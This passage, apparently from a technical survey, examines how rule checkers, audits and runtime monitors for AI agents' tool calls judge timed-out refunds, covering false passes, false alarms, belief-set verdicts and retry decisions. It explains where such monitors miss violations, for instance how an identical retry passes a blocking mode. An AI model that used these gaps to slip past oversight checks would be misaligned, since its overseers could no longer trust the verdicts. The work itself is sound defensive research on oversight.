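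If the lookup times out, the software has to record some text, such as "Error: request timed out", because in Agent-C's formal model a run continues only once the output is a non-empty string.

| Condition | Lookup returns the owner's ID | "Error: user not found" | "Error: request timed out" |
|---|---|---|---|
| output is not "Error: user not found" | true | false | true |
| output equals the owner's ID | true | false | false |
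| order exists | true | true | true |
| agent may read the order | yes | no | no |

The timeout message passes the condition on the error text because that condition excludes only one other message. Whether the order exists does not depend on the lookup. Only the comparison with the owner's ID stops the agent, and it works because a failed lookup is very unlikely to return the right ID by chance.

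Kamath and colleagues also had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, write rules from the shop's policy. Its rule for reading a customer's profile requires an earlier email lookup whose output is not "Error: user not found", but it does not check that the output matches the customer whose profile the agent wants. A timed-out lookup would therefore let the agent read anybody's profile. The handwritten rule includes this check. Kamath and colleagues consider both versions correct. On the ordinary retail tasks, both sets of rules gave 100% conformance and 42.11% of tasks completed within the policy, so those tasks evidently did not expose the gap.

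If a refund returns only "ok", a rule has nothing to compare. Agent-C could instead query the payment service's state and permit a refund only if the order has none yet. Kamath and colleagues assume that this state is "globally consistent" and that no other process changes it. That may hold for a shop's own database, but a query to an outside payment service is just another read-back, and in histories B and C it could miss the refund as call 2 did. Agent-C would then permit call 3.

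Rules in Agent-C can refer to outputs only when they look back from one call to an earlier one. A rule that the agent must close every file it opens cannot refer to the output of the closing call, so a closing call that timed out satisfies it. Rules that forbid a sequence of calls, a natural way to ban a second refund, cannot refer to outputs either, so they count requests rather than completed refunds. Kamath and colleagues prove that every run that ends normally complies with Agent-C's rules, but the proof covers only the log, so a compliant run can still leave a file open.

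A written policy is sometimes ambiguous about whether it limits calls or their effects. The shop's policy allows the agent only one call to the tool that changes the items in an order. It adds that the call changes the order's status and rules out further changes, which is a reason to limit effects rather than calls. If the call times out before it reaches the shop, the agent may repeat it under a limit on effects but not under a limit on calls, so whoever formalises the policy has to choose between the two readings.

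### Counting requests and counting acknowledgements

A checker can count every request in the log as a refund, or only those that returned "ok". The refund log has two requests, only one of which returned "ok", so the first method reports a violation of the single-refund rule and the second doesn't.

| Method | Refunds counted | Verdict | History A: one refund | Histories B and C: two refunds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
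| count requests | 2 | violated | false alarm | correct |
| count acknowledged calls | 1 | satisfied | correct | false pass |

In a live system, the error can also change what happens, because a checker that counted requests would block call 3, which in history A is the only call that pays the customer. In AgentLTL's mildest blocking mode, the agent could still get the refund through by repeating the identical call immediately after the warning, which the software treats as a deliberate override. A blind retry is also an identical call, so this exception allows the behaviour most likely to create duplicates.

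For the refund-before-email rule, the errors are reversed. Suppose the agent had emailed the customer right after the timeout in call 1. A checker that counts requests finds a refund before the email and passes the run, even if the refund never ran. A checker that counts acknowledged calls finds no refund and raises an alarm, even if the refund committed and only the response was lost.

A checker that counts every refund request can count refunds that never happened, which makes a rule that forbids refunds appear broken and a rule that requires one appear fulfilled. A checker that counts only acknowledged calls can miss real refunds, which has the opposite effect. The table below assumes that the log is accurate except for a refund that timed out.

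| Type of rule | Example | Error from counting requests | Error from counting acknowledged calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| at most once | one refund per order | false alarm if a request never ran | false pass if a timed-out request ran |
| required before | no confirmation email before the refund | false pass if the refund never ran, or ran after the email | false alarm if the refund ran before the email |
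| eventually | every accepted return leads to a refund | false pass if the refund never ran | false alarm if the refund ran |
| never after | no refund after the shop closes its books | false alarm if a request sent after closing never ran; false pass if one sent before closing ran afterwards | false pass if the refund ran after closing |

A developer who worries more about false passes than false alarms could count every requested call when a rule forbids an effect, and only acknowledged calls when a rule requires one. For an approval rule, the checker would treat every attempted deletion as a deletion but accept an approval only if the call returned it. This method needs no new data and would fix the problem with confirm_for_deletion.

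A checker that counts both requests and acknowledged calls can still reach the wrong verdict when the log puts an effect in the wrong place or leaves one out. Suppose a rule forbids refunds after a shop closes its books at 18:00. A refund request times out at 17:59, and the refund commits at 18:01. Counting requests puts the refund before closing, and counting acknowledged calls finds no refund, so both methods pass the run although the refund broke the rule. Both methods also count one refund instead of two when the network delivers a request twice and each delivery causes a refund, because the log contains only one request and one "ok". After a false success, both count a refund that never happened, because the log contains a request and an "ok" for it. Checking a rule properly therefore requires a third verdict, undetermined, and a way to work out when it applies.

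### Audits that compare the log with the world

Some audits look beyond the log. Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, proposes one for software that asks a person or a written policy to approve every irreversible action. The software logs the request, the decision and the result under a shared identifier. After the run, the audit compares two collections: D, the changes it observes in the world, and S, the log entries for approved actions that succeeded. It looks only at the type of action and its target, and keeps count of repeats. The run passes if

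D = S.

If D contains a change that S lacks, the audit reports that something bypassed the approval step. If S contains an entry with no matching change in D, the audit reports a forged log.

If a call fails, the software logs an error, and Metere includes a broken network connection among the causes. But a refund request can commit just before the connection breaks. The refund then belongs to D, while its log entry is an error and does not belong to S. The same audit applied to refunds would give these findings:

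| What happened | Refunds in D | Refunds in S | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| history A | 1 | 1 | match |
| history B | 2 | 1 | bypass |
| history C, audit before the late commit | 1 | 1 | match |
| history C, audit after the late commit | 2 | 1 | bypass |
| the only refund commits, the answer gets lost, and the agent does not repeat it | 1 | 0 | bypass |
| one request arrives twice | 2 | 1 | bypass |
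| a refund succeeds, but the audit's query is out of date | 0 | 1 | forged log |

The audit detects the double delivery that both ways of counting the log miss, so observing the world adds information. But it labels the duplicate a bypass, although the agent asked for approval and got it. Worse, it flags the agent that sent one request, paid the customer once and sensibly did not repeat the call. In history C, the finding depends on when the audit runs.

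In *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes*, Metere (2026) states that the audit deliberately leaves entries marked as failed out of S. A half-finished operation therefore looks like a bypass, as Metere acknowledges. To fix this, the checker could search for an approved request with an error entry before reporting a bypass. If one exists for the same action and target, the call probably took effect despite the error. If there is no request at all, the bypass verdict is correct. The shared identifiers make this search easy, though two failed requests for the same order would leave it unclear which one had committed.

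Metere, who develops the software, tested the audit in 27,000 simulated runs and reported no mistakes. A fifth of the runs had no fault. The others contained a change made outside the approval step, a fabricated log entry, an approved action that silently did nothing, or an action on the wrong target. None contained a lost acknowledgement, so the test does not show whether the audit raises false alarms after timeouts. The audit also ignores the content of an action, so a $60 refund would match an approval for $80.

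### A record with room for an unknown outcome

A checker can use only what the record contains, so better logs would prevent some of these errors. Kekatos and colleagues propose twelve fields: the actor, time, session, tool, action, object, recipient, source, the source's trust level, any approval number, and the state before and after the call (state_before and state_after). Together, these fields would support rules about deadlines and approvals that existing collections cannot test. But they do not include the outcome, the attempt number, the idempotency key or the return value, which even AgentLTL's four-part record contains.

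Without an outcome field, a reader has to infer from state_after whether a call worked. After the timeout in call 1, the software could copy the state before the call, in effect recording that no refund happened, or enter the expected state, in effect recording that one did. It could also query the service and store an empty list that may be out of date. If it left the field blank, a reader could not tell an unknown outcome from a field that nobody filled in.

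The record needs additional fields that keep what the software knows apart from what it infers. For the two refund requests, they could look like this, with invented times and a made-up refund number:

| Field | Call 1 | Call 3 |
|---|---|---|
| intended action | refund for the returned item | refund for the returned item |
| attempt | 1 | 2 |
| idempotency key | none | none |
| time sent | 12:00:00 | 12:01:10 |
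| time the wait ended | 12:00:30 | 12:01:11 |
| return value | timeout | ok, refund 8841 |
| outcome | unknown | took effect |
| evidence for the outcome | none | the service's answer |

The intended action and attempt number show that the two calls were meant to produce one refund, so a checker would not mistake them for refunds of two returned items. If both calls had carried the same key, the checker could also infer that at most one refund had resulted, but only if the service was known to honour the key, because some services ignore keys.

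An entry needs both the time the software sent the request and the time it stopped waiting. With only one timestamp, a checker could measure a documented delay from the wrong moment and misjudge when an empty answer becomes conclusive. An entry for a read also needs to record how far out of date its answer may be. For a batch, the outcome field needs one value per item, because "partly done" does not identify the customers who still need their money.

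If a later query settles the outcome of call 1, the software should add a new entry that points to call 1 and leave the original entry unchanged. Whether call 3 was justified depends on what the agent knew when it sent the request. If the software replaced "unknown" with "never ran" the next day, a reckless repeat would look careful. The software can log an answer that arrives after the time limit in the same way, even if it keeps that answer from the model, as the Model Context Protocol recommends.

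The software around the agent can record times and keys, but it can number attempts only if it tracks which calls belong to the same intended action. It depends on the tool to report the outcome, and if the tool returns "error" for every failure, the software cannot tell different kinds of failure apart. Kekatos and colleagues similarly warn that a column for approval numbers stays empty if the user never gets a turn to approve anything.

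## Checking a rule against every history that fits the record

A checker can list the possible effects of each uncertain entry in the log, build a history for every combination of those effects, and apply the rule to each history. The verdict is "satisfied" if the rule holds in every history, "violated" if it holds in none, and "undetermined" otherwise.

### Verdicts from possible histories

Bollig gives the method an exact form. Let S be the set of all executions that a system can produce, w one of them, and obs(w) what an observer has seen of w up to now. An observer who has seen u knows that φ holds if

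for every w in S with obs(w) = u: φ holds in w.

A monitor is a program that checks a rule as the record grows. It returns "true" if the observer knows that the rule holds, "false" if the observer knows that it does not, and "?" otherwise. For a log of tool calls, everything known about the tools is used to decide which executions S contains. For example, if a service never pays twice under one idempotency key, S contains no execution in which it does.

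Applied to the refund log, the method gives a different kind of verdict for each of the two rules.

| History | Refunds | At most one refund | No email before a refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: call 1 never ran | 1 | holds | holds |
| B: call 1 committed before the agent asked for the list | 2 | broken | holds |
| C: call 1 committed after the list but before the email | 2 | broken | holds |
| C: call 1 committed after the email | 2 | broken | holds |
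| Verdict | | undetermined | satisfied |

The email rule is satisfied because call 3 made a refund in every history, and the agent sent the email only after call 3 returned "ok". This assumes the "ok" was true and meant that the refund had committed. Under that assumption, the timeout in call 1 doesn't affect this verdict.

In Bollig's notes, a "?" can also mean that the execution is not over and may still satisfy an "eventually" rule. This mostly doesn't apply to a finished log, but a request still in flight can commit after the last entry. The possible histories of such a log therefore continue past its end, as the last version of history C does.

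Some rules have a firm verdict even when the effects are unknown, because they concern what the agent knew. The condition of Liu and colleagues for an unprotected repeat, that the original attempt must have ended without effect in every world that fits the evidence, is a rule of this kind. Bollig's logic has an operator K for "the observer knows that", so the condition can be written as

G(repeated → K ended without effect).

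Call 3 breaks this rule in every history, so the verdict is "violated". A checker with the same log entries and documentation as the agent can always work out what the agent knew, so it never returns "undetermined" for a rule of this form. To judge call 3, the checker must use only the entries before that call.

### Keeping a set of states

If k calls timed out and each may or may not have run, up to 2ᵏ histories fit the record. A program can check the single-refund rule without listing them all, because the rule depends only on how many refunds have taken effect. Histories with the same number of refunds so far can be treated as one. The program can keep a set of possible counts and update it at every log entry.

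1. Start with the set {0}.
2. If a refund request returns "ok", add one to every count in the set.
3. If it returns an error that excludes an effect, leave the set unchanged. Antithesis' *A distributed systems reliability glossary* calls such errors definite, and calls an error indefinite if the operation may have happened or may still happen.
4. If it returns a timeout or another indefinite error, keep every count and also add each count plus one.
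5. If a read excludes some of the counts, remove them.
6. At the end, return "satisfied" if every count is at most one, "violated" if every count is at least two, and "undetermined" otherwise.

For the refund log, the set of possible refund counts goes from {0} to {0, 1} after the timeout. The empty list may be out of date, so it doesn't rule out either count. The "ok" changes the set to {1, 2} and the email doesn't change it, so the verdict is "undetermined".

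Bollig calls a set of this kind a belief set and proves that it gives the right verdicts. After each entry, the set contains exactly the states that an execution matching the record so far could have reached. This is true before the first entry. When an entry is added, any execution that matches the record is one that matched it before, plus one more event. So if the program applies every event that would look like the new entry to every state in the set, it misses no possible state and adds no impossible one.

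That proof assumes that every event leaves at least an empty entry in the record. In one of Bollig's examples, the observer detects a hidden error because of its empty entry. A late commit, however, doesn't leave even an empty entry in an agent's log. Bollig notes that his constructions also work when hidden events leave no entry. The program must then allow for a hidden commit between any two entries, so it has to track which requests could still commit.

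The second number in each state counts the requests in flight. In the table, (1, 0) means one refund made and no request in flight, and (0, 1) means no refund made and one request in flight.

| Log entry | Possible counts | Possible counts with requests in flight |
|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | (0, 0) |
| call 1: timeout | 0, 1 | (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) |
| call 2: empty list, possibly out of date | 0, 1 | (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) |
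| call 3: ok | 1, 2 | (1, 0), (2, 0), (1, 1) |
| call 4: ok | 1, 2 | (1, 0), (2, 0), (1, 1) |

Here the second number, the count of requests in flight, does not change the verdict, but it does when reads are always current. The empty list in call 2 then proves that no refund had committed by that point. A program that stores only the number of committed refunds removes the 1, which leaves {0}. It moves to {1} after call 3 and returns "satisfied", which is wrong in history C. A program that also stores requests in flight removes only (1, 0). It keeps (0, 1), where the request may still commit, so the verdict stays "undetermined".

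Using pairs of counts instead of a list of histories reduces the number of cases to check, and the reduction grows quickly with the number of timeouts. If each of k timed-out calls never ran, committed or is still in flight, there are 3ᵏ combinations but only (k + 1)(k + 2)/2 different pairs.

| Timed-out refunds for one order | Histories, ran or not | Counts | Histories, including in flight | Pairs |
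|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 11 | 59,049 | 66 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 21 | 3,486,784,401 | 231 |

How much a program saves depends on the rule. The single-refund rule treats every order separately, so the program can keep one small set per order. A rule that relates ten orders may need a state with a yes or no for each of them, which makes 1,024 possible states. But that number depends only on the rule, so a longer log doesn't increase it.

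### Uncertain order

A late commit can also leave the order of effects unknown when their number is harmless. Suppose a customer has disputed a charge, and the shop's rule is that no refund may take effect after the dispute is closed, because the bank then returns the money itself:

G(refunded(o) → ¬P closed(o)).

The agent requests the refund, gets a timeout, and closes the dispute, which returns "ok". The single-refund rule holds, since there was at most one refund. The dispute rule holds if the refund never ran, or if it committed before the dispute was closed, and fails if it committed afterwards, so its verdict is undetermined. Finding exactly one refund in the service's list the next day would not change that, because the refund could have committed before or after the dispute was closed.

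Timestamps can settle the order of the refund and the closing of the dispute. Suppose the agent sent the refund request at 12:00:00 and the service never carries out a request more than 90 seconds after the agent sends it. The refund then took effect by 12:01:30 or not at all. If the agent sent the request to close the dispute at 12:02:00, the rule is satisfied in every history. If it sent that request at 12:01:00 and got the "ok" two seconds later, the refund may have come before or after the dispute closed. Without a documented limit, no gap between the two requests is long enough to rule out a refund after the dispute closed.

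A commit time from the service's own records would also help, but if another service records the disputes, comparing the two times assumes that the two services' clocks agree.

When an agent sends two requests at once, the record doesn't show which took effect first, even if both return "ok". The same is true of two items in a parallel batch.

### Unanswered calls in concurrent programs

The treatment of unanswered calls comes from the theory of concurrent programs, in which several processes use the same data at the same time. In 1990, Herlihy and Wing, in *Linearizability*, defined when a shared object such as a queue behaves correctly. They describe an execution as a sequence of requests and responses, and call a request pending if no matching response follows it. The object is correct if somebody can add responses for some of the pending requests, drop the others, and arrange the remaining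 calls one after another so that two conditions hold:

- the arrangement is legal for the object, so that a queue, for example, returns its items in the order in which they were added;
- if one call had its response before another began, it comes first.

Suppose process A starts to add x to a queue and has no response yet when process B removes x. This is acceptable because A's call may have taken effect before its response. If two processes each remove y but y was added only once, no arrangement of the calls is legal.

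In a log of tool calls, a timed-out request may or may not have run, and if it ran, its effect may have occurred at any time after the request. A checker must not treat the timeout as a response, because that would rule out commits that happened after the timeout.

Herlihy and Wing want to know whether the object could have behaved correctly, so they need only one arrangement that works. A checker of an agent's conduct takes the service's known behavior as given and needs every arrangement to lead to the same verdict. Linearizability therefore supplies the set of possible histories, but not the rule for drawing a verdict from them.

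The second condition, as printed in 1990, mishandled pending requests. Sela, Herlihy and Petrank (2021) point this out in *Linearizability*, a correction with the same main title as the original paper. The condition refers to the order in the original record, where a pending request has no response and so does not count as a complete call. Read literally, it lets a checker place the effect of a pending request before calls that had already finished when the request was sent. Suppose a manager approves a refund, the agent then requests it, and the request times out. Under the literal reading, the refund could have come before the approval, so a rule against unapproved refunds would be undetermined. Under the corrected condition, every history satisfies the rule.

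Jepsen applies this method to distributed databases, which it tests by cutting network connections while clients read and write. According to *Jepsen etcd and Consul*, it records every operation as "ok" if it definitely occurred, "fail" if it definitely did not, and "info" if its outcome is unknown. An "info" operation might complete weeks later, so Jepsen treats it as overlapping with everything that follows, which the article says greatly increases the work of verification. Recording a timed-out read as "fail" reduces that work, and is safe because a read changes nothing whether it ran or not. A checker of tool calls can do the same with timed-out lookups.

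Jepsen's first test of etcd, a small database that other programs use for coordination, found that a read returned 1 after a client had changed the value from 1 to 4. Many operations had overlapped, so the checker had to consider 12,929 possible worlds with different orders. The value was 4 at the time of the read in every one of them, so the violation was certain even though nobody could say which world was the real one.

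### Uncertain events in logs

Taleb, Khoury and Hallé apply the same idea to checking rules in *Runtime Verification Under Access Restrictions*. They replace each event in a trace with the set of events that may have occurred, and call the result a multi-trace. A checker forms every trace that takes one event from each set, runs an ordinary monitor on each trace, and collects the verdicts.

Their program also avoids listing the traces, by storing only how many lead to each state of the monitor. If n traces lead to a state and c of the possible next events lead from there to another state, the program adds n × c to that other state's count. The work grows in proportion to the length of the trace and the size of the monitor. It can grow exponentially with the number of yes-or-no variables that describe an event, but ten variables are enough to distinguish 1,000 kinds of events. In experiments,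 the program handled traces of a million events.

Because the program counts traces, it can also report what share of them leads to each verdict. Taleb and colleagues offer this share as an indication of how likely the verdict is, but it should not be read as a probability. For the refund log, the share depends on how finely one divides the possibilities, even though the evidence stays the same. If we distinguish only whether call 1 ran, one of two traces breaks the single-refund rule. With histories A, B and C, it is two of three. If history C is divided by whether the late commit came after the list, after call 3 or after the email, it is four of five.

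Process mining, the analysis of event logs from business software, has terms for uncertain log entries. *Conformance Checking over Uncertain Event Data* (Pegoraro, Uysal and van der Aalst, 2020) allows an entry to have a set of possible activities, a set of cases it may belong to, or an interval instead of an exact time. An event is "indeterminate" if it is in the log but may not have happened. Uncertainty is strong if only the possible values are known, and weak if their probabilities are known too. A timed-out refund is an indeterminate event whose time interval starts with the request and ends at the latest possible commit, if there is one. Its uncertainty is strong because an agent's log contains no probabilities.

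A few uncertain events can produce many possible histories. Pegoraro and colleagues give an example trace with five events. One event has three possible activities and another has two. A third event may not have happened or may have happened in any of three positions, and the last may not have happened. Even if all five belong to the same case, this gives 3 × 2 × 4 × 2 = 48 combinations.

Pegoraro and colleagues calculate the best and worst possible scores for how well the trace agrees with the prescribed process, instead of returning a verdict. Such bounds can be more informative than "undetermined". In the refund log, the shop issued either one or two refunds, so it has overpaid by at most 80 dollars.

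Their marks apply only to events in the log. If a network delivers a request twice, the second execution has no entry, so someone who knows the network has to add an indeterminate event for it. A log of tool calls can therefore have missing events, imprecise events and events in an unknown order, all at once. In their survey *Uncertainty in runtime verification* (2023), Taleb, Hallé and Khoury found that most methods handle only one or two of these problems.

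### Comparison with three-valued logic

A simpler method keeps a single history in which each fact is true, false or unknown, and combines the facts using the logician Stephen Kleene's truth tables. "X and Y" is false if either part is false, and "X or Y" is true if either part is true. If one part is unknown and the other does not determine the result, the result is unknown. The negation of an unknown fact is also unknown.

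This requires a record that distinguishes "unknown" from "false". Ferrando and Malvone (2024), in *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information*, point out that standard monitors treat a missing fact as false. In their case study, a simulated robot inspects a nuclear plant and should abandon its mission only if it detects gamma radiation. If the trace contains a return to base but no radiation, a standard monitor reports a violation, although the sensor may have failed. Ferrando and Malvone therefore use two entries for each fact, one for "true" and one for "false", and the fact is unknown if neither is present.

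On the refund log, Kleene's tables give the same verdicts as checking every possible history. Call 3 made a refund, but it is unknown whether call 1 did. "Both made a refund" is therefore unknown, so the single-refund rule is undetermined. "At least one made a refund" is true, so the email rule is satisfied. The two methods agree whenever the unknown facts are independent and each appears only once in the rule.

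They differ when the facts are linked. Suppose calls 1 and 3 carried the same idempotency key and the service is known to honour it. After the "ok" for call 3, exactly one refund exists, but either call may have produced it.

| | Call 1 made the refund | Call 3 made the refund | At most one refund | A refund before the email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History 1 | true | false | true | true |
| History 2 | false | true | true | true |
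| Kleene's tables | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |

Both rules hold in both histories, so both are satisfied. In Kleene's tables, each call is unknown by itself, which loses the information that exactly one of them took effect. Both rules therefore come out undetermined, although it doesn't matter to the shop which call took effect.

This case is easily fixed by recording one fact, "a refund was made under this key", instead of one fact per call. But whoever writes the checker has to foresee every such link. Suppose that in the recall where ten customers were owed a refund, the wrapper returned only "7 of 10 succeeded". Three customers have no refund in each of the 120 possible histories, so if the agent reports the recall as settled, it has broken the rule in all of them and the verdict is "violated". Kleene's tables instead return "unknown", because they combine ten facts that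 are each unknown.

Taleb and colleagues make the same criticism using a thermometer whose reading may be off by a degree. If the temperature could be 19, 20 or 21 degrees, a three-valued record marks each value as unknown, which also allows cases where none or all three are right. A multi-trace avoids this within one event but not between events, because the checker chooses from each set independently. For two attempts under one key, a multi-trace would include a history in which both made a refund, unless the monitor records the keys already used. In the state-set method, the state has to include those keys.

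There is still a good case for Kleene's tables. Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu (2019), in *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams*, use them in a monitor for distributed systems whose messages may arrive late, out of order or never. The monitor's record starts as a single gap in time. A message can split a gap at some moment, add facts about that moment, or close a gap by establishing that nothing happened in it. Basin and colleagues prove that when their monitor returns "true" or "false", every complete history that fits the record gives the same answer. The tables can therefore fail to give a verdict even when all those histories agree, but they cannot give a wrong one if the record is correct.

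In an expressive rule language, it can be impossible for a monitor to always report a verdict as soon as all histories that fit the record give the same one. Basin and colleagues consider the contradictory rule "p always holds, and at every moment p will later fail to hold". Every history violates it, so a perfect monitor would report a violation before anything had happened, while theirs waits until p fails. A perfect monitor could be used to determine whether any given rule contradicts itself. No program can do that for their language, which includes time limits. A perfect monitor is possible for ordinary temporal logic, but its size can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the rule. Rules such as "at most one refund per order" need only a few states, so the exact method takes very little computation there. The tables become more useful for long rules with deadlines and data.

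### New evidence and wrong assumptions

Correct new evidence about a call removes histories from the set. A rule that holds in every history, or is broken in every history, has the same status in all those that remain. Further correct evidence therefore can't change a firm verdict, only an undetermined one. Basin and colleagues prove the same for their monitor.

Suppose the checker of the refund log can query the payment service after the agent has finished.

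| What the checker finds | Histories left | At most one refund |
|---|---|---|
| lookup of call 1: ended without an effect | A | satisfied |
| lookup of call 1: committed | B and C | violated |
| lookup of call 1: still in progress | A, and C with the commit still to come | undetermined |
| list with two refunds | B and C | violated |
| list with one refund, possibly out of date | A, B and C | undetermined |

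The third row includes A because a request in progress can still fail. The safest way to use such an answer is to attach it to the entry for call 1 and rerun the algorithm from there, because filtering the final set can lose information. For example, if two refund requests time out, the possible refund counts are 0, 1 and 2. A lookup that finds the first request committed rules out only 0, and so does one that finds the second committed. Filtering with both answers therefore leaves {1, 2}, although both refunds were made. Rerunning the algorithm with both answers gives {2}.

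Taleb and colleagues prove that if the set of possibilities for each event always includes the event that really occurred, the collected verdicts include the true one. If a set omits the real event, this guarantee fails and even a firm verdict can be wrong. The proof by Basin and colleagues similarly requires that components send no false messages. A tool that returns "ok" for a refund it never made breaks that condition.

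The table applies different assumptions about the tools to the same refund log.

| Assumptions | Possible refunds | At most one refund | No email before a refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| "ok" is true, no double delivery, the list may lag, late commits are possible | 1 or 2 | undetermined | satisfied |
| the same, but the list is always current | 1 or 2 | undetermined | satisfied |
| the same, but the list is always current and there are no late commits | 1 | satisfied | satisfied |
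| as in the top row, but the network may deliver a request twice | 1 to 4 | undetermined | satisfied |
| as in the top row, but the "ok" for the refund may be false | 0 to 2 | undetermined | undetermined |

Only the third row gives a firm verdict on the single-refund rule. If its author was wrong about the list or about late commits, and B or C happened, the checker reports "satisfied" while the customer has 160 dollars, and nothing in the log would reveal the mistake. An author who trusts no tool's answers, as in the bottom row, will never get a false verdict but will hardly ever get a firm one.

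The record sometimes reveals a wrong assumption. If the lookup finds that call 1 ended without an effect but the list contains two refunds, no history in the top row fits. The network may have delivered call 3 twice, or a colleague may have refunded the order by hand. As with the condition of Liu and colleagues, the program must check separately for an empty set of histories, or it would return whichever verdict it tested first.

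## Acting on an undetermined verdict and reporting it

A checker that reads a finished log can leave a verdict undetermined, but a monitor that sits between an agent and its tools must either let the next call through or stop it. In the refund log, this choice comes at call 3, when it is unclear whether call 1 has already paid the customer.

### Allowing, blocking, settling and asking

The monitor can add the next call to every possible history and check the rule in each. If the call doesn't break the rule in any of them, the monitor can safely allow it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) uses the same idea for learning agents that observe only part of their surroundings. A "shield", software that blocks unsafe actions, tracks the set of states the agent may be in. To update the set, the shield needs to know which changes are possible but not how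 likely they are.

At call 3, a second refund would be a duplicate if the first has committed or is still in flight, so the monitor can't safely allow it. It can allow a lookup or a refund for another order. For other rules, the safe response may differ.

| Rule | Next call | If the monitor allows it | If the monitor blocks it | Evidence that would settle the matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at most one refund | second refund | breaks the rule if the first refund ran or still will | safe | proof that the first refund never ran and never will |
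| no email before the refund | email | breaks the rule if no refund has run | safe | one matching refund record |
| every accepted return leads to a refund | second refund | safe | breaks the rule if the first refund never runs and nobody pays later | one matching refund record |
| no refund after the shop closes its books | closing the books | breaks the rule if the refund is still in flight | safe | proof that the refund has committed or never will |

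Asking a person is safe for all four rules if that person can find out what happened. The operator in Limbo always could, but a shop employee may see the same outdated list of refunds as the agent. The call also stays blocked until the person answers, so a deadline can pass first.

Existing systems differ in their defaults. *Soteria* (2026), which enforces a verified plan while an agent runs, returns an execution error to the model and lets it retry. If a timeout counts as an execution error, the retry can pay a customer twice. *CARE* (2026) screens shell commands and sends the ambiguous ones to a language model, which denies them when it is uncertain. Here the uncertainty is about whether a command is dangerous, but the default can cause similar problems, because the task may need the denied command.

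Blocking can itself break a rule. Suppose the shop requires at most one refund and also that the customer eventually gets the money. In history A, only a second request pays the customer, so a permanent block breaks the "eventually" rule. In histories B and C, a second request results in the customer being paid twice.

Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) prove in *ADF-EA* that no controller can avoid this conflict if evidence never arrives and the service can neither recognise duplicates nor undo an effect. Under these conditions, a controller cannot guarantee together that it never falsely claims completion, never causes a duplicate and always finishes the task. The reasoning is the same as in the earlier proof about late commits, but that proof assumed that the agent must finish within a fixed time, and this one sets no time limit.

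A monitor that blocks a call therefore needs a way to hand the case on. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* recommends human approval for high-stakes decisions in addition to automatic enforcement. The guard in Li's experiments blocks a repeat that it cannot verify and tells the model to ask the operator. When Li removed only this block, the duplicate rate of the two models that the guard helps most rose from 36% to 38%. The effect may be small because Limbo has only one kind of write that agents cannot read back. In another test the operator never answered, and the rate with the guard stayed at 34%. But guarded agents asked the operator in only 6% of those episodes, so the test is weak evidence of what happens when agents depend on an answer.

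### Weighing a duplicate against an omission

For some rules, the owner would accept an occasional breach if avoiding it cost more. Let p be the probability that the first call took effect or still will, D the cost of a duplicate, and O the cost of an omission. The expected cost is

p × D if the agent repeats the call, and (1 − p) × O if it does not.

Repeating is cheaper when p < O / (D + O).

Suppose a second refund costs the shop the full 80 dollars, and a missing refund costs 20 dollars in staff time and goodwill before the customer complains and gets paid. The threshold is 20 / (80 + 20), or 20%. Suppose also that the shop can ask somebody who knows the true outcome for 5 dollars.

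| Chance that the first refund took effect or still will | Repeat | Do not repeat | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $4.00 | $19.00 | $5.00 |
| 11% | $8.80 | $17.80 | $5.00 |
| 35% | $28.00 | $13.00 | $5.00 |

Asking has the lowest expected loss whenever p lies between 6.25% and 75%. The two-way comparison matters mainly when nobody can be asked, or when the loss from asking is nearly as large as the loss from a mistake.

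The probability p that a timed-out refund committed has to come from outside the log. The shop could estimate it by matching old timeouts against the payment service's ledger. Suppose that of 1,000 timed-out refunds, 300 committed promptly, 50 committed late and 650 never ran. Before any check, p is 35%. The agent then reads a list that shows nine in ten of the prompt commits, and the list is empty. It would be empty for 30 of the prompt commits, all 50 late ones and all 650 refunds that never ran, so p falls to 80 / 730, or 11%. Repeating the refund is now cheaper on average than giving up. A perfectly current list would lower p only to 50 / 700, or 7%, because it still couldn't show the late commits.

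The shop would need separate estimates for timeouts and 500 errors, and for each service. An average from ordinary weeks may be badly wrong during an outage. Limbo's rates can't replace these estimates, because Li chose how often each fault occurred.

Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, argues that people who must decide without such a probability need not pick one hypothesis and act as if it were true. He favours the minimax-regret criterion, which measures how far each option falls short of the best choice in every possible situation and selects the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. Here the largest shortfall is 80 dollars for repeating, 20 for not repeating and 5 for asking, so the agent should ask. If nobody is available, it should not repeat.

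As the cost of a duplicate grows, the threshold for p approaches zero. The comparison then gives nearly the same decisions as the rule of Liu and colleagues, which allows a repeat without a valid key only if the first attempt certainly ended without effect. That rule is better for payments too large to risk sending twice.

### Missing evidence in ADF-EA

ADF-EA, from Huawei, controls how agents operate devices such as heaters and robots. For each device function, a contract states when an agent may use it, what effect it should have, what evidence proves that effect, and what the agent may do after an interruption. An acknowledgement from the device never proves the effect. When the software checks a required effect, the result is "satisfied", "unsatisfied", "insufficient evidence" or "unknown".

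When evidence about an action is missing, outdated or conflicting, the software may only observe again, within a fixed limit, or stop, because none of these conditions proves that the action failed. To authorise a retry, it needs valid evidence that the effect is absent, an unused retry allowance, and a contract that permits the retry and accounts for earlier attempts that could still take effect. If the agent rewrites its plan, the unresolved action and the remaining allowances carry over.

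The software handles a change after a confirmed success differently. If an agent opened a cabinet, a sensor confirmed it, and somebody later closed the door, the agent may reopen it without using up a retry, because the original action succeeded.

Li and colleagues compared ADF-EA with three other methods in 17 simulated situations with faults such as outdated or missing evidence. The agent could properly finish the task in 14 situations and should stop in the other three. Each method ran once per situation on the same scripted requests, without a language model. ToolGate, an earlier system, checks conditions before and after each call.

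| Method | Finished with valid evidence | Forbidden calls | Of these, improper repeats | Stopped although it could finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADF-EA | 14 of 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ToolGate | 9 of 14 | 10 | 7 | 5 |
| algorithm of Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues | 12 of 14 | 14 | 11 | 0 |
| no checks | 11 of 14 | 14 | 10 | 0 |

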